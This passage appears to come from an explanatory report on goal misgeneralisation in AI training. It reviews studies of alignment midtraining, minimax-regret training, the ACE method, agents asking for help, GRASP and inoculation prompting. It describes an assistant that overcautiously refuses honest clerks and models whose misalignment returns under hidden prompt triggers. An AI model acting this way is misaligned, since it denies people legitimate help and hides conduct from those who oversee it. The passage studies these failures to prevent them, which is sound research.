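The share of distinguishing cases that training needs depends on the task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze games: one where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in a corner, one where the cheese is usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. Ordinary training needed distinguishing cases in about 10% of levels in the corner and keys games, but only 1% in the dish game.

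A small share can also be decisive in language models. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a task in which a model chooses one of five ships for a trading run, either by picking the cheapest crew or by following a charter of seven rules. They first trained GLM-4.5-Air on documents describing dispatchers who follow the charter. This technique, *alignment midtraining*, is meant to give a model the right motive before it is trained on examples that fit several motives.

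The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which profit and the charter led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. They repeated the fine-tuning after replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite training on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of charter documents.

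This suggests that a few correctly labelled requests from clerks could influence the assistant more than a long written policy about fairness, though a few wrong labels could mislead it just as much. The two charter-trained models also gave similar answers when asked about the charter, so asking the assistant about its policy might not reveal the difference.

A written policy also did little for rules without examples. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time with training on the charter documents and 19% without it. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%.

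The main difficulty is knowing what to vary. The CoinRun experimenters knew that the coin's position mattered because they had fixed it themselves. A company might add clerks to its pilot but choose only those who write formal English, and the assistant could then rely on formal English alone. Shah and colleagues point out that developers often miss the relevant variety even in image classification, and that many features of the world, such as the absence of a pandemic, stay constant throughout training.

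### Searching for the situations a system handles worst

A search for distinguishing cases needs a way to recognise them without knowing the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use *regret*, the gap between the best reward that any policy could expect in a situation and the reward that this policy can expect there:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here π is the policy, θ is the situation, V is the expected reward, and the maximum is over all possible policies π′. Ordinary training maximises the average reward over the training distribution. *Minimax-regret* training instead minimises the policy's largest regret in any situation.

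The two methods choose different rules in the earlier worked example. Suppose a correct decision earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and each of the four groups, such as trustworthy outsiders, counts as a situation.

| Rule | Average regret in training | Largest regret for any group |
|---|---|---|
| Trust people who fit the profile | 0.01 | 1 |
| Judge trustworthiness with 5% error | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Ordinary training favours the profile rule because trustworthy outsiders are only 1% of the examples. If they were rarer, the profile rule's average regret would fall, but its largest regret would remain 1. Minimax-regret training therefore favours the rule based on trustworthiness, however rare those outsiders are.

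Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average reward in later use is within ε of the best possible for any mix of the covered situations. The proof assumes that the policy can observe which situation it is in. If it can't, the bound must also include the regret that no policy could avoid, such as the 5% error in the table.

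Training on the situations with the lowest reward wouldn't be enough, because it could concentrate on any requests that contain too little information for anyone to judge. Even the best policy does badly on those requests, so their regret is low.

The researchers approximated minimax-regret training with two programs that store levels with high estimated regret and repeatedly train the agent on them. The more flexible program also makes small changes to these levels. In the corner game, every version learned to seek the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. When the more flexible program could calculate regret exactly, its agents generalised well in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

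The other versions fell short of the theory. They failed when distinguishing levels were too rare, because a program can store a rare level only after encountering one. If there were no distinguishing levels, the flexible program could succeed only if its changes could create them.

Developers also can't usually calculate regret exactly. The practical estimate replaced the best possible reward with the highest reward the agent had earned in that level. In the keys game, agents rarely earned a high reward by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate was unreliable and the flexible program did worse than ordinary training.

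The assistant could have the same problem. If it had always refused honest clerks, its highest past reward on their requests would be zero, and so would its estimated regret. The company would have to supply the correct decisions itself, for example by writing test requests from clerks it has defined as honest and entitled to ask. These requests would help only if they contained realistic evidence of honesty.

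### Keeping several explanations open

Developers can also train models that agree on the known examples but disagree on new ones. A person then looks at a case where they disagree and says which model is right. The new examples don't need labels in advance, so the company could use warehouse requests that nobody has reviewed.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a method of this kind, called ACE, in *CoinRun*. Their agent first trained on levels where the coin was always at the right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward. ACE compared these levels with the training data and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin.

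A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two goals. For a second agent, a person saw one image representing each goal and picked the coin. That agent then trained for 100,000 more steps in the new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward. The researchers compared both agents with an ordinary agent and a baseline that moved and jumped to the right without looking for the coin.

| Agent | Levels in which it reached the coin |
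|---|---|
| Coin-blind baseline | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent, no human choice | 65.42% |
| Agent after one human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent beat the baseline by only 3.63 percentage points, possibly just by avoiding hazards. The agent with the human choice beat the baseline by 16.20 points. In one level, this agent went back for a coin that the standard agent ignored while jumping against the right-hand wall.

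This agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, although the paper's title claims to solve goal misgeneralisation. Unlike the standard agent, it also practised in the new kind of level, so some of the gain may come from practice. The study covers one game, and ACE is a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI, the company that employed Armstrong.

When one model trusts the clerk and another refuses her request, the company could show the request to a reviewer. This works only if one of the models has learned roughly the right rule and the reviewer knows the right answer. One yes-or-no answer can decide between two rules, but it would take at least twenty to identify one of the 1,048,576 profiles that twenty attributes can form.

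The assistant could instead refer a request to a person whenever its candidate rules disagree. Shah and colleagues warn that requiring all the rules to agree may make a system too cautious, while averaging the rules makes the result depend heavily on how likely each one seemed at the start.

### Agents that ask for help

An agent that learned the wrong goal might still recognise an unfamiliar situation and ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun. They trained an ordinary agent with the coin at the far right and an expert with the coin in random places. When the ordinary agent asked for help, the expert chose its next action.

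The ordinary agent got the coin more often with help than without it. In one set of tests, it asked for help when it was unsure which action to take, but it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. The researchers then tried a program that detects unusual images or unusual activity inside the agent's network. This worked somewhat better, especially when the program used the network's activity.

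Asking an expert for help at random moments worked about as well as asking when an observation was unusual, and significantly better than asking when the agent was unsure. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests helped because they brought in the expert early, before the agent could make a mistake.

The agent may have asked too late because its network hardly represented the coin. To test this, the researchers trained two programs on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask. The first used the game's images and had the agent ask 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The second used only the agent's internal features and had it ask 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one, mostly near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Both programs did very well, but they had trained on levels a real developer wouldn't have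 in advance.

An assistant that has learned the profile may similarly refuse the warehouse clerk with complete confidence, so referring only uncertain cases to a person wouldn't help her, but random checks would sometimes include her. In the worked example, checking 5% of the next 1,000 users would cover about 36 trustworthy outsiders and nine untrustworthy ones. Adding them would bring the pilot's totals to 46 trustworthy outsiders and 499 untrustworthy ones. The probability that an outsider with a favourable reading is trustworthy would then rise from 28% to about 64%, enough for the assistant to trust her.

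These checks would also fill in some of the missing outcomes for refused people, if the reviewers could find out who was honest. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) provides tests for a harder version of the problem, in which an agent has no contact with an expert during training but must still learn when to hand over control.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that learning by trial and error works only if no single mistake causes irreparable harm. The company can apologise to a clerk and release her file later, but it can't recall a confidential file from a fraudster, so it might require a person to approve every release of a sensitive file, even to an engineer the assistant trusts, and check a random sample of refusals.

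### Blocking a direction during fine-tuning

Some researchers try to change what fine-tuning teaches without changing the examples. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) propose GRASP, which assumes that an unwanted trait shared by all the examples will leave the strongest single pattern in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights.

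GRASP fine-tunes the model twice. After the first round, it finds the strongest pattern in the change to each weight matrix, described by an output direction u and an input direction v. It then discards those changes and starts again from the original model. At each step of the second round, it removes the part of the gradient g (the proposed direction of change) that lies along the pattern:

g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

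The term in angle brackets measures how much of the pattern the gradient contains. The model can still use anything it had already learned along that direction, but it can't easily learn to rely on that direction more.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on emergent misalignment. After ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code, 4.0% of a 32-billion-parameter model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. With GRASP, none were. The model still wrote insecure code, as it was trained to, in 92.3% of cases, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. For a much smaller model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5% without making it learn the medical task less well.

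The researchers also removed the direction from the trained medical model's internal activity whenever it answered. This reduced misaligned answers to 0.3%, but the model refused 65 of 800 questions, and its score for following the medical lesson fell from 2.28 to 1.18 out of 5. Removing a concept after training can therefore remove something the model needs for its task.

A third test is closer to the company's problem because the unwanted trait happened to accompany the task in the training data. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of which leaned politically right. The model's probability of leaning right on unrelated political topics rose from 33.6% to 47.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 39.7% with GRASP. The quality of its financial advice fell from 1.69 out of 5 to 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP, so the original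 model was better on both measures.

GRASP works only if the task is varied and the unwanted trait is consistent and surprising to the model. The company's pilot may not meet these conditions. Deciding whom to trust could be too simple a task to separate from the profile, and the profile may consist of several cues with different directions. If the strongest pattern were the general lesson "grant valid requests", GRASP would block that instead. It also leaves earlier associations alone by design, so it wouldn't remove a dialect prejudice the model had already learned from web text.

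### Prompts that limit what fine-tuning teaches

A simpler method is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leave it out when people use the model. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising during training, which reduces the pressure on the model to adopt it everywhere.

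The company could fine-tune its assistant with the instruction "Trust only engineers who write formal English" and remove the instruction afterwards. This is meant to make the assistant attribute the pattern to the instruction instead of learning it as a general rule. But the instruction already explains almost every label in the pilot, so the assistant might learn nothing about honesty either. The company would also have to know the profile to write the instruction.

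Even when inoculation prompting appears to work, the behaviour can return in particular contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that the method removed misalignment from standard tests on three datasets, but it came back when they restored the prompt. Harmless prompts of a similar form and prompts with the opposite meaning could also trigger it. Training on answers the model had written itself, or on examples that included reasoning, reduced the problem without eliminating it.

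*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports similar results for an invented marker used during training. Every related cue tested increased misalignment, although the effect of synonyms and negated instructions varied widely between training runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt was more likely to bring back the behaviour if it produced internal activity similar to that of the training prompt. Similarity in internal activity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording, so it could help testers choose which prompts to try.

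Mixing good examples into the training data can leave the same kind of hidden trigger. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string. In another experiment, some models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations were still misaligned on prompts with coding cues.

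These experiments used deliberately harmful examples, so they don't show how often correct feedback would leave a hidden profile. They do suggest that, after inoculation, the assistant might treat clerks fairly in ordinary tests but favour engineers again when a request mentions the engineering department. The company should include such mentions when it tests pairs of requests that differ only in who is asking.

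*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a possible repair in which the model learns to give its normal answers even when the inoculation prompt reappears. Developers would still need to check whether other phrases trigger the behaviour.

### Does greater capability help?

Some argue that more capable systems should generalise better. Shah and colleagues note that larger models, more data and more computing power often improve robustness. In the worked example, an assistant that could judge honesty with less than 2% error would trust honest outsiders even after training on the flawed pilot. The persona effects on refusals also shrank in newer models from two of three families.

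Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that more capable systems could be better at finding the rare situations where an agent has high regret. Such systems could keep pace as adversaries with the agents being trained, but only if someone uses them for that purpose and supplies correct rewards.

The opposing argument is that greater capability makes a system better at pursuing whatever goal it has learned. Ngo and colleagues, for example, describe an agent that plans more skilfully towards the wrong goal. A more capable assistant might also give clerks more persuasive explanations for refusing them.

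A capable system also tends to correct its factual mistakes, but not its mistaken goals. If it makes an arithmetic error while designing a bridge, the design fails a check and the system can look for the cause. But if its goal is to help engineers, refusing an honest clerk doesn't interfere with that goal, so the system has no reason to change. It might correct itself if it also wanted to do what its trainers intended, but training would first have to give it that goal.

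This argument is weaker if the assistant only believes that engineers are more honest. A more capable assistant should then make better use of evidence that the clerk is honest, if it can get it. But when it refuses a request, it doesn't find out what would have happened if it had agreed, and greater intelligence alone won't give it that information.

The experiments by Baines and colleagues don't fully support either side. The charter documents had no effect on a model with 4 billion parameters but influenced models with 12 billion to about 110 billion, so a model needed some capability before the documents could instil the intended motive. But a small share of conflicting examples could override that motive at all three larger sizes. Even the largest model still needed examples that clearly showed which motive was right.
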